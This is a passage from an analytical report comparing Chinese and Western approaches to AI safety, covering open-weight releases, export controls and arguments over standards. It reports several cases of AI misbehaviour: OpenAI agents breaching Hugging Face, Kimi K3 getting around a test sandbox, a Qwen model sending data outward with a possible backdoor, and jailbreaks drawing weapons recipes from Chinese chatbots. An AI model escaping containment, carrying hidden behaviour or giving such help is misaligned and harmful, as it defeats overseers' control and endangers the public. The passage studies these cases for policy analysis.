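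Nemotron's result suggests that at least part of the gap in refusals comes from the difference between closed services and open-weight models, rather than from the developer's country. The size of that part remains uncertain because Nemotron is only one model and Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from Superagent. A better comparison would test several open models from each country without filters, and several online services from each country with their filters on.

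## What open weights change

When OpenAI found that Astra could break into well-defended systems, the company could still decide who would get to use that ability. Moonshot gave up that choice for Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, when it posted the model's weights for anyone to download. Some of what looks like a Chinese approach to safety follows from releasing weights, and a French or American company that does so faces the same limits.

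### Why most Chinese models are open

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they control, as GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains. If people could download Claude, they could run it without paying Anthropic.

Chinese developers give up some of that income partly because they are short of chips. The Jamestown Foundation reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it releases a model's weights, other companies can run that model on their own hardware, outside programmers can improve it, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it.

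Trust is another reason to release weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then changed course after DeepSeek became famous for its open R1 model. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said the company had to release weights to enter the American market because Americans would not accept an online service from a Chinese company. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the business plan as giving away the weights and selling the products around them.

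The Chinese state benefits too, because ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the growth of open models but might not last.

Some Chinese companies keep models closed, as ByteDance does with Doubao and Alibaba did with Qwen 3 Max, which it sold only as an online service. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that Alibaba also held back its strongest Qwen 3.6 model, probably to support its large cloud business, but resumed releasing its "Max" weights with Qwen 3.8. These explanations are commercial and do not involve a model passing or failing a safety test.

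### Which safeguards survive a download

Frontier safety frameworks mostly assume that the developer still controls a model after release, but the developer loses that control once someone else has the weights.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a jailbreak succeeds | Still present, but users can train it out |
| Filters on requests and answers | Check every conversation | Gone, unless the new host adds its own |
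| Account monitoring | Lets the developer find and ban abusers | Gone |
| Access limits | Let the developer choose who gets which abilities | Gone, though hardware costs exclude some people |
| Withdrawal or repair | Takes effect for every user | Does not reach existing copies |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Limits what the model knows | Still works until someone trains the knowledge back in |

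A downloaded model still refuses some requests because its refusals are part of the weights. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that people can get past an open model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Some open models rarely refuse to begin with. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model refused none of the firm's questions on safety grounds.

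Filters and monitoring depend on whoever runs the model. A cloud company that hosts an open model can screen requests and close accounts, but a criminal can choose a different host or use a private server.

Hardware costs limit who can run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. An engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the weights changes little, since few people could run such a model on a scale that threatens China, and the United States already has stronger ones. The argument is weaker for people outside China, who may face attackers with less money and more modest targets. An attacker can also rent hardware or use a smaller model.

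Removing dangerous training data is the longest-lasting safeguard, but it had a limited effect at Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor on the company's hacking test, and the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain the model would otherwise have made. Moonshot's team concluded that better coding data had improved the model's hacking along with its other abilities. Data removal may work better for biological weapons, because a model can excel at programming without learning how to grow a virus.

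Publishing weights therefore changes what a developer needs to test. When deciding whether a model is ready for release, the developer can count only the safeguards that will still work once the weights are public. The public can turn an open-weight model into something close to the version OpenAI's testers use in-house, which rarely refuses requests.

### The case for openness as a safety practice

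Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can inspect a model they possess. In the autumn of 2026, the research firm Cohere Labs found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on a local machine, sometimes tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server. It happened in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. According to Colville, other security firms reproduced the behaviour and looked for a trigger that would suggest a deliberate backdoor. Zenity Labs found no clear one. None of the firms ruled out a backdoor, but each thought an accident was more likely. Outsiders could not have checked for this behaviour in a closed service, because every request already goes to the developer's server.

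The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with some government funding. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that inspection of the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3.

However, inspecting a model's weights does not show which safety tests the developer ran or what it did about the results. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) points out that most Chinese developers also keep their training data and training code private.

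A second argument for open models is that they stop a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the American government not to restrict open-weight models, warning of "a small number of single points of failure". GZERO Media notes that open models increase demand for Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips, so both companies have a financial interest in the outcome. Their argument may still be right, but it is about monopoly and sudden loss of service, not the concern about weapons.

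Open release can also make many products dependent on a few base models. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face use a Chinese base model. When so many products share a few base models, a flaw in one model can spread widely, as TC260 warned in 2025.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

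The best-known example of defensive use comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset, ran code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker left a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company did not yet know that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's agents.

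Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened, so it first sent the logs to leading American models through their online services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

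Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped the team build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company said the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's account is first-hand and specific, although the company's main business is distributing open models. The account is good evidence that a capable open model can help defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for loosening safeguards on hosted models, and Hugging Face itself said the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company advised having a capable model checked and ready before an attack.

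A closed developer could solve part of the problem by verifying defenders in advance, as OpenAI does with its trusted-access programme. Hugging Face would then have got its analysis, but it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. An open model avoids both problems. An equally capable American or French open model would have worked as well as a Chinese one.

GLM-5.2 was useful, and is also risky, because it will work on exploits, as CAISI observed in its tests. This helps investigators who need to understand an attack as well as criminals who need to carry one out.

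### What a developer cannot take back

The main argument against open release is that nobody can reverse it. In August 2026, weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, researchers said the model had got around a sandbox in which UK AISI was testing it, according to a Reuters article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn a closed model for every user. Because the weights were open, the company could publish a better version but could not make anyone delete the old one.

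Testing before release is more important for open models because the developer has only one chance to act on the results. Testers often learn how to draw more capability from a model months after it appears. A closed developer that underestimated its model can add safeguards then, but an open-weight developer has to allow for such discoveries when deciding whether to release.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models, with wider release only when there is credible evidence that the developer can contain the risks. It is hard to decide what evidence is enough, because tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that no one will ever make it dangerous.

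Supporters of open release can reply that attackers gain little if comparable abilities are already available elsewhere. UK AISI estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. But a comparable closed model can still refuse a request, and its developer can ban the user. And if a company released an open model that matched the strongest closed ones, security teams would not have had those months to fix the flaws it could find.

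Chinese scholars have made similar objections. The Jamestown Foundation describes a proposal by Huang Li for a list of models whose weights developers may not release. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second test would bar the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, though Moonshot designed the model to find and repair software flaws. It would also bar the release of models that defenders like Hugging Face want.

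### Nationality or release model?

Samm Sacks argues that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server, not who made the model, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. She was talking about data. A business sends information to a Chinese company when it uses that company's online service, but keeps the information on its own machines when it runs a downloaded copy, barring rare faults like the one in Qwen. Her point also applies to misuse, because the server's operator decides whether to filter requests and monitor users.

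Whether a model's safeguards survive depends on how the company releases it, whatever country the company comes from. ByteDance can filter, monitor or withdraw Doubao much as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Meta and the French company Mistral can do none of this once people have downloaded their models' weights. Meta faced this problem before Moonshot did, and Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese developers built their first models on Meta's open Llama.

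The release model less easily explains what companies publish about their tests. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Meta had published results on hacking and on biological or chemical risks for its leading model, while Mistral, like the three Chinese companies, had not. Meta's results do not necessarily cover the models whose weights it releases. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites Meta's small Muse Glimmer as an open model that can run on a personal device. A test of a larger flagship would not show what someone could do after retraining Muse Glimmer.

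Moonshot published hacking scores for K3.1 Pro, which is more disclosure than the institute found from Mistral in June, so nationality alone does not explain which developers publish safety results. Releasing open weights does not prevent a company from reporting on catastrophic risks either, since Meta has done both.

A developer's nationality still affects which laws it must follow, what political views it trains into the model, and which government can stop a release. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that China does not dominate the field. To make an American model safer, its developer would still have to remove dangerous knowledge, test the model with its refusals trained out, and be willing to withhold the weights.

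### How Beijing weighs the risks

The Chinese government had not settled whether open-sourcing the country's best AI models was safe when a Concordia AI newsletter posed the question in its headline on 30 September 2026. Xi Jinping had called for open source and openness at the World AI Conference in July. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (CNAS, 2026) notes that he also called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the same speech. Webster's reading is that Xi wants both development and security, and that officials have not decided how to balance them. This fits the speech better than Homeland Security News Wire's description of Xi's support as unconditional.

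Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risks unacceptable. He considers what might change their minds:

- Political dissent is an unlikely reason, because China already monitors its internet closely and large models are expensive to run.
- A cyberattack on important Chinese systems could be enough, especially if a Chinese model made it possible and damaged the country's reputation.
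- Proof that a model can help someone create a new pathogen might also lead to controls, though officials could respond by requiring developers to remove data or train refusals.

Chinese officials may also expect advance warning of new dangers. If American models are about six months ahead, American companies will probably encounter a new danger first, and Beijing will have time to block a release. This depends on the Americans noticing the danger and telling others about it, and on the gap staying that wide. K3.1 Pro is only three points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important hacking benchmark, so the warning time for cyberattacks may be short.

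Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium agrees that a major security incident could change Beijing's policy. Based on Beijing's response to Covid-19, she thinks the government would restrict releases without telling the world what had happened.

Officials and experts have been preparing less drastic controls. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to the Jamestown Foundation. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers register basic open models, put frontier ones through a security review and, in principle, keep the most sensitive technology closed. In a September report, Z.ai and Concordia AI identified removing dangerous training data as a possible safeguard. At the World Internet Conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company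 was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The AI entries cover large models, chip designs, computing clusters, and agents for sensitive settings such as defence. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports at once. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim registration system.

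For a model above any of three thresholds, an exporter would need a licence for the weights and for private technology such as source code, architecture and training methods.

| Threshold | Chinese models that met it when the draft appeared |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ computing operations in training | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
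| A place in the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency | Depends on the ranking |

Accounts differ on whether China's proposed AI export controls would cover only models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls apply to large or highly ranked models trained on such data. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists the data and the size and ranking thresholds as separate grounds for control. If a model must meet both conditions, developers could avoid the controls by training only on ordinary public data.

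China's draft export controls do not ban open-weight releases. They exempt weights that are already public and foreign use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let companies proceed with exports once they had registered them. Releasing new weights might still require registration, since they are not yet public. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

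Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model with strong hacking ability, on 5 November, during the draft's comment period, so the draft evidently did not stop the release. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now.

The commerce ministry says its aim is safety. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. That explanation fits the controls on hacking tools. It fits the thresholds for frontier models much less well, because a top-ten rank for usage or training efficiency is weak evidence of danger, and a model could even need a licence for being among the ten safest in the world.

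Other details suggest that China wants to keep valuable technology at home. The same proposal covers solar modules and gene therapies, and it would require a licence when a foreign buyer takes control of Chinese technology. The licence rule comes after Beijing reversed Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese origins. ChinaTalk therefore classes the controls on frontier models mainly as protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities mainly as protecting the state. It also quotes Xi as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security, so Chinese officials may see no conflict between the two aims.

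The published descriptions of the draft mention no requirement to test, before releasing a model's weights, whether it could escape human control or help people develop biological weapons. A model could be dangerous in either way and still fall below the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Licensing officials could ask for such tests in future, and they would at least learn from registration which models companies were about to send abroad.

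## The arguments from context and from law

Neither Chinese law nor the draft export controls require a company to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Western critics blame the companies as well as the law for this gap. Defenders of Chinese practice reply that a foreign standard does not suit Chinese conditions, or that Chinese companies need no safety frameworks because the state already regulates them.

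### The argument from context

When Chinese developers answered their Western critics in February 2026, they stressed the "cultural context" of AI safety, according to The Star. Written out in full, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Risks and values differ from one society to another.
2. A safety standard expresses the risks and values of the society that produced it.
3. A foreign standard therefore misjudges local practice.

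The first premise is true of many risks. Sacks writes that Chinese rules often follow incidents at home. When Baidu deployed a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, taxi drivers protested because they feared for their livelihoods, and the country's leaders took notice. Chinese courts have also ruled in favor of people who lost their jobs to AI. According to a University of Cologne blog article on the April 2026 rules for companion chatbots, Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a distinct category of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track unemployment or loneliness.

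Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies discuss. If it is not, the difference is one of timing and will shrink as Chinese models improve. Xu's doubt is also a reason to test, because a company needs to test a model to learn whether it has reached the risky level.

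The second premise is weaker because a standard expresses the values of the people who wrote it, and a whole society rarely writes one. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* argued in 2023 that the Chinese government, which has less need to compromise, can regulate AI according to "Xi Jinping’s conception of right and wrong". In the United States, OpenAI's staff wrote the company's thresholds without voters' approval.

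Standards also combine values with facts. OpenAI's High threshold for biology rests on the value judgement that preventing mass death is worth great trouble. Whether a model gives a novice meaningful help is a question of fact, and the answer is the same in China and the United States. Societies can still disagree about how much risk to accept and how much to give up to reduce it. CAICT, for example, ranks severe harms lower if it considers them unlikely. A government that expects AI to make its people much richer may also tolerate less delay.

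The conclusion therefore holds only for the parts of a standard that depend on local values or conditions. Those parts are larger for some kinds of harm than for others.

### Insults, political speech and pathogens

| Case | Do risks and values differ? | Does a foreign standard misjudge local practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and taboos | Yes, with language, law and custom | Often |
| Political speech | Governments differ; how far their citizens do is hard to know | It may blame a company for obeying the law, but it can still identify what users lose |
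| Help with a pathogen | Very little | No, apart from details of the test |

A tester who translates a list of English slurs into Chinese will miss much of what offends people in China and may flag harmless words. Taboo subjects also differ. Scientific American reported that draft Chinese rules would bar chatbots from producing material on gambling, as well as obscene or violent content. Gambling is illegal in mainland China apart from state lotteries, but legal in much of the United States. A chatbot that explains betting odds could therefore fail a Chinese test and pass an American one without either test being wrong. The argument from context holds here, but it also limits Chinese standards, since a chatbot adapted to Chinese taboos may not suit users in Brazil.

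Some harms in this area are common to most societies, and Chinese companies may do well at limiting them. *Peking szembe néz a „példátlan kockázatokkal”* (2025), from the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Hírlap, cites foreign researchers who found that, on some measures, Chinese chatbots produce less violent and pornographic material and less often steer users towards self-harm. A company could not take credit for that result while rejecting all foreign standards.

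In the sample questions that the China Media Project examined, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism. The group also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

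The Chinese and American governments clearly have different values here. It is harder to tell how far their citizens' values differ, because people in China cannot campaign openly against the rules, so their silence is not evidence that they agree. Chinese society also includes Uyghurs who want to keep their culture alive. The argument from context explains why a company trains its model to give such answers, since it could otherwise lose permission to operate, but it does not show that the answers help the person who asked. Nor is it a defence against the Western frontier safety frameworks, because they set no standard for political speech.

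A contagious virus is equally dangerous in China and the United States, and both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Moonshot's conduct suggests that it also regards helping someone with a pathogen as dangerous. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, the company began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Mint does not report whether the instructions would have worked, so the episode is better evidence of Moonshot's attitude than of its models' abilities.

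Context affects how to run the test and can change its result, but the test is still needed. A tester should ask the questions in Chinese as well as English and consider what equipment and laboratory services a local novice could buy.

The argument is also about who sets the standards. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* describes Beijing's wish for an equal role when countries set AI standards. Someone can agree that biological weapons threaten everyone and still object to letting American companies decide how much risk is acceptable. That objection is a good reason to write standards jointly, but it does not excuse a developer for having no thresholds, especially since Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have already published a Chinese set.

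### The argument from law

The second defence accepts that frontier safety frameworks are useful in the West but denies that Chinese companies need them:

1. Western companies wrote frameworks because their governments had left a gap in the law.
2. The Chinese state has filled that gap with binding rules.
3. The absence of company frameworks in China is therefore no failing.

The first premise is mostly right as history. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before any American state had a law on frontier models. But companies kept their frameworks after such laws were passed. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine feature about the World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes that three American states now require top developers to disclose how they test for "catastrophic risks", and California holds companies to their own frameworks. Legislators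 had good reason to keep these documents, because a developer knows more about its unreleased model than any official does. This is also true in China, so even a complete Chinese law would probably require companies to write down their own tests and thresholds.

#### Whether the law covers the same harms

The second premise holds for prohibited content, where the Chinese state demands more than most Western companies promise. It fails for chemical and biological weapons. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reported in September 2026, drawing on The New York Times, that the law requires no tests for these dangers. A draft cybercrime law would narrow the gap for hacking by requiring companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to create malicious code.

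Courts may also fill part of the gap, because liability gives companies a reason to test even if no official tells them which tests to run. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, in cases ranging from self-driving cars to price discrimination. Scholars with government ties have proposed going further and requiring AI providers to prove they were not responsible.

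That incentive works well for car accidents but is too weak for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it thinks only of money, it will spend up to $100 million on prevention, a fiftieth of what the danger would justify. The same problem affects any company that could cause more harm than it can pay for, including American ones. To recover damages, a victim would also have to trace an epidemic or a cyberattack back to a particular model.

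#### Whether the public can see compliance

Anyone can check whether a Chinese company follows the content rules by asking its chatbot about Taiwan, but outsiders cannot see the test results that the company sent to the regulator. The authorities do publish some enforcement figures. Magyar Hírlap reports that they removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI content in a three-month campaign. This shows that officials are active, but not how many models passed their tests or how well.

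According to NDTV, Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. That share is much higher than SemiAnalysis's 3.6% of releases, presumably because Concordia counted companies, and a company could qualify by reporting on a single model.

A defender can answer that the public doesn't inspect medicines or nuclear reactors either, but relies on officials to do it. A confidential review by a competent regulator may be more thorough than a company's system card for its own product. But outsiders then need a reason to trust the regulator. The China Media Project describes the CAC as a body directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, which gives it a clear interest in political content but a less obvious interest in risks related to virology. CNA adds that China has not proposed placing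 independent monitors inside AI companies.

#### What happens to users abroad

The Interim Measures cover only services in mainland China, so the filing system does not protect someone who runs a Chinese model in Nairobi if the model encourages self-harm or assists a criminal. The political restrictions may still affect that person, because developers train some of them into the weights. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that worldwide adoption of Chinese models can replicate these controls and entrench views that Beijing favours.

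One of the China Media Project's tests supports her. The group published a DeepSeek answer on Uyghur culture obtained through OpenRouter, an outside company that provides access to many models, so DeepSeek's website filters probably did not cause the censorship. A foreign user can therefore receive the censorship without the consumer protection. Anyone who has the weights can try to train the restrictions out, but few ordinary users will.

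Defenders may say that protecting Kenyans is Kenya's responsibility. That is reasonable for taboos and consumer rights, which Kenya can regulate when a company offers a service there, but much less so for dangerous capabilities, because only the developer can test a model during training and withhold its weights.

### Binding rules and withdrawable promises

Even so, the argument from law rests on a real weakness of the Western approach, which is that a company can change its own policy whenever it likes. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it loosened its commitment to pause. A Chinese company that breaks a binding rule can lose its service, and some companies withdrew products because of the rules on companion chatbots. An enforced rule does more to protect a teenager who is growing dependent on a chatbot than a voluntary policy about biological weapons does.

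Scholars disagree about how much protection Chinese rules give in practice. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argued that measures such as those on generative AI "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". She thought that people had focused on the restrictions and overlooked how the measures help the industry by giving companies information and coordinating their work. She wrote this two years before the rules on companion chatbots, which do more for users than the measures she examined.

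The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that China's draft rules on generative AI could protect millions of people if officials enforced them consistently, because they banned discrimination, made developers liable and restricted the profiling of users. The draft was also clearly meant to strengthen an authoritarian system, so Chinese users may gain protection from companies but lose some protection from the state.

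A government can also withdraw protections. TC260's 2024 document told providers to watch for help with biological and chemical weapons, but the national standard dropped that warning the following year. Local officials may neglect rules that remain in force, because Beijing also judges them on growth. Alex Colville of the China Media Project points to environmental rules in the 1990s, and to a driverless car that ran over two pedestrians in Hunan in 2025 even though China had standards for such vehicles. One accident is weak evidence about enforcement in general, but the conflict between growth targets and safety rules is well documented in China.

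### Judging Chinese developers by their own standards

Severe harms cross borders, so foreigners have a legitimate interest in how a developer tests its models. Chinese officials reason this way about American models. According to CNA, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. Other countries can be concerned about Chinese models for the same reason.

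An interest in the outcome does not settle which standard to apply. Critics can avoid that dispute by using standards that Chinese institutions have already endorsed:

- The Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.
- Seventeen Chinese companies promised in 2024 to test their models for severe threats and to disclose what the models can and cannot do.
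- The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, as AI Frontiers reports.
- An expert commentary on the CAC's website explains that the 2025 safety framework aims to prevent a loss of control that would threaten human survival, according to CNA.
- Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

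MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Xi's remark and many similar ones. MIRI, an American institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, chose statements that show a wish to cooperate, so its memo is not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion. The memo is still enough to refute the claim that concern about loss of control is purely Western.

The companies' promises matter most, because official speeches do not bind a developer. Judging a company by its own promises does not depend on a Western value. A signatory of the 2024 commitments that has published nothing about its model's dangerous abilities has not kept its promise to disclose what the model can and cannot do, at least for severe threats. It may have kept its promise to test, since it could have done so without outsiders knowing.

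Colville thinks the signatories understood "safety" mainly in political terms, which offers a possible defence. But the companies promised to look for severe threats, and help with a biological weapon is a severe threat under any political system. The signatories did not promise thresholds or a rule on halting development, so the pledge is no basis for criticising DeepSeek or Alibaba for lacking either. Z.ai is the exception because it promised both in Seoul.

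### Why Beijing might want frontier safety frameworks

The Chinese government has practical reasons of its own to require frontier safety frameworks. Magyar Hírlap notes that AI now appears in the national emergency response plan alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Officials can prepare for an earthquake without a company's help, but they need developers to warn them early about a dangerous model. Requiring developers to tell the regulator when a model reaches a set capability threshold would provide that warning.

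Chinese officials could add tests for hacking and biological weapons to the existing filing procedure, so such a system would not require a new kind of regulator. But officials would need more technical expertise to judge the answers.

Such frameworks could also help Chinese companies sell abroad. As evidence of a commercial motive, Colville quotes an official commentary that says the 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework should "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand globally. If he is right, Chinese companies have a reason to do more testing, because foreign customers can learn more from published test results than from a statement of principles.

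Beijing has reasons to hesitate. Tests take computing power that Chinese companies lack, and published results could reveal weaknesses to rivals, although confidential reports to the regulator would avoid this. Officials may also believe they can respond after something goes wrong. NDTV describes a common view in China that the state could shut down a rogue AI, cut off the internet and detain the people responsible. These measures might work against a chatbot on a server in Hangzhou, but they would not retrieve model weights that people abroad have downloaded or stop an epidemic.

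### The dispute over China as a model

In December 2025 the journal Nature published a commentary titled "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". According to the China Media Project, the commentary argued that China's dedication to regulation made it well suited to lead international work on AI. It urged other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed that July.

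Colville responded a week later with a test. A scientist quoted in Nature had called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world, but Colville's group got DeepSeek-R1 to give instructions in English for making fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also gave detailed recipes. OpenAI closed the group's accounts after the group tried one of the prompts. The Chinese models took about five minutes to break, while some of the unnamed models UK AISI had tested took up to seven hours.

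The test supports Colville's main point that having many rules does not guarantee protection. It is also consistent with the filing standard, which does not require red-teaming. According to Magyar Hírlap, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment likewise told reporters that Chinese chatbots can be easier to jailbreak in English.

The evidence has limits. Colville calls the instructions accurate but does not mention any check by a chemist or biologist, and instructions for a Molotov cocktail are easy to find without AI. The results also date from 2025. Seven months later, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, so at least one Chinese developer had improved its safeguards.

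Colville also argued that Beijing sees AI first as a source of national standing. The government's 2017 development plan listed international status as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. He therefore expected "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflicted, and thought Xi's public support for open source made it impossible to reverse that policy. The draft export controls of October 2026 cast some doubt on his open-source prediction because they would let officials stop releases, although the controls may serve national interests more than safety.

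WAICO has since become a working project. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Russia, became founding signatories, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary written in the hope that the effort fails. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a strategy of winning over Global South countries and setting norms with their help. Cheap models that anyone can download make China's offer attractive. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* adds that the Trump administration left a vacuum China was glad to fill.

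None of this shows that WAICO will reduce the risks of frontier models. *From innovation to deployment* finds that China's promises of inclusive governance centre on states and "lack operational substance". A country may join WAICO for access to technology and training without endorsing China's rules on content or safety.

The Nature commentary combined a claim about China's record with a recommendation to engage. China regulates content and consumer products extensively, but catastrophic risk much less. The recommendation does not depend on a good record, since a country that builds frontier models belongs in any talks about them. Colville agrees that China "has to be at the table" but doubts that it should lead. In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment suggested another form of engagement, urging foreign policymakers to study Chinese regulations carefully and learn what they could, even if they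 disagreed with the content. For example, a European regulator could copy the rules on companion chatbots without joining WAICO or adopting "core socialist values".

### What survives of each argument

The argument from context holds for insults, taboos and other harms that depend on local custom, and it gives Chinese experts a fair claim to help write any shared standard. For political speech, it is a reason to blame the government more than the company. It fails for pathogens and large cyberattacks, where the harm does not depend on culture and Chinese institutions have called for action.

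The argument from law holds where a binding Chinese rule covers the harm, as with prohibited content and companion chatbots. In those areas, the lack of a company policy is not a failing. The argument also shows that a safeguard need not be a company document. If Chinese regulators required tests for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and controlled the release of models that crossed them, a Chinese developer could match the substance of a Western framework without publishing one. Regulators do not yet require this, and the existing rules do little to protect people who download the models abroad.

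## The arguments from double standards, rivalry and capability

Defenders of Chinese developers also argue that American companies do not meet the standards they recommend, that American calls for caution serve American interests, and that Chinese models are too weak to need the same safeguards.

### Broken promises

The clearest evidence for a double standard is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to take risks. A Chinese developer can fairly ask why it should adopt a rule that Anthropic has given up.

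The complaint shows that a Western pledge guarantees little, but not that having no pledge is better. Critics noticed Anthropic's retreat because they could compare the old text with the new one. The company also still publishes thresholds and reports on its risks, which no leading Chinese developer is known to do in the same form. A critic who applied the same standard to every developer would fault DeepSeek for never making a pledge, as well as Anthropic for weakening its own.

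### Incidents at American laboratories

The most serious known incidents of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' control happened at American companies. The table adds two milder cases involving Chinese models.

| Incident | What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
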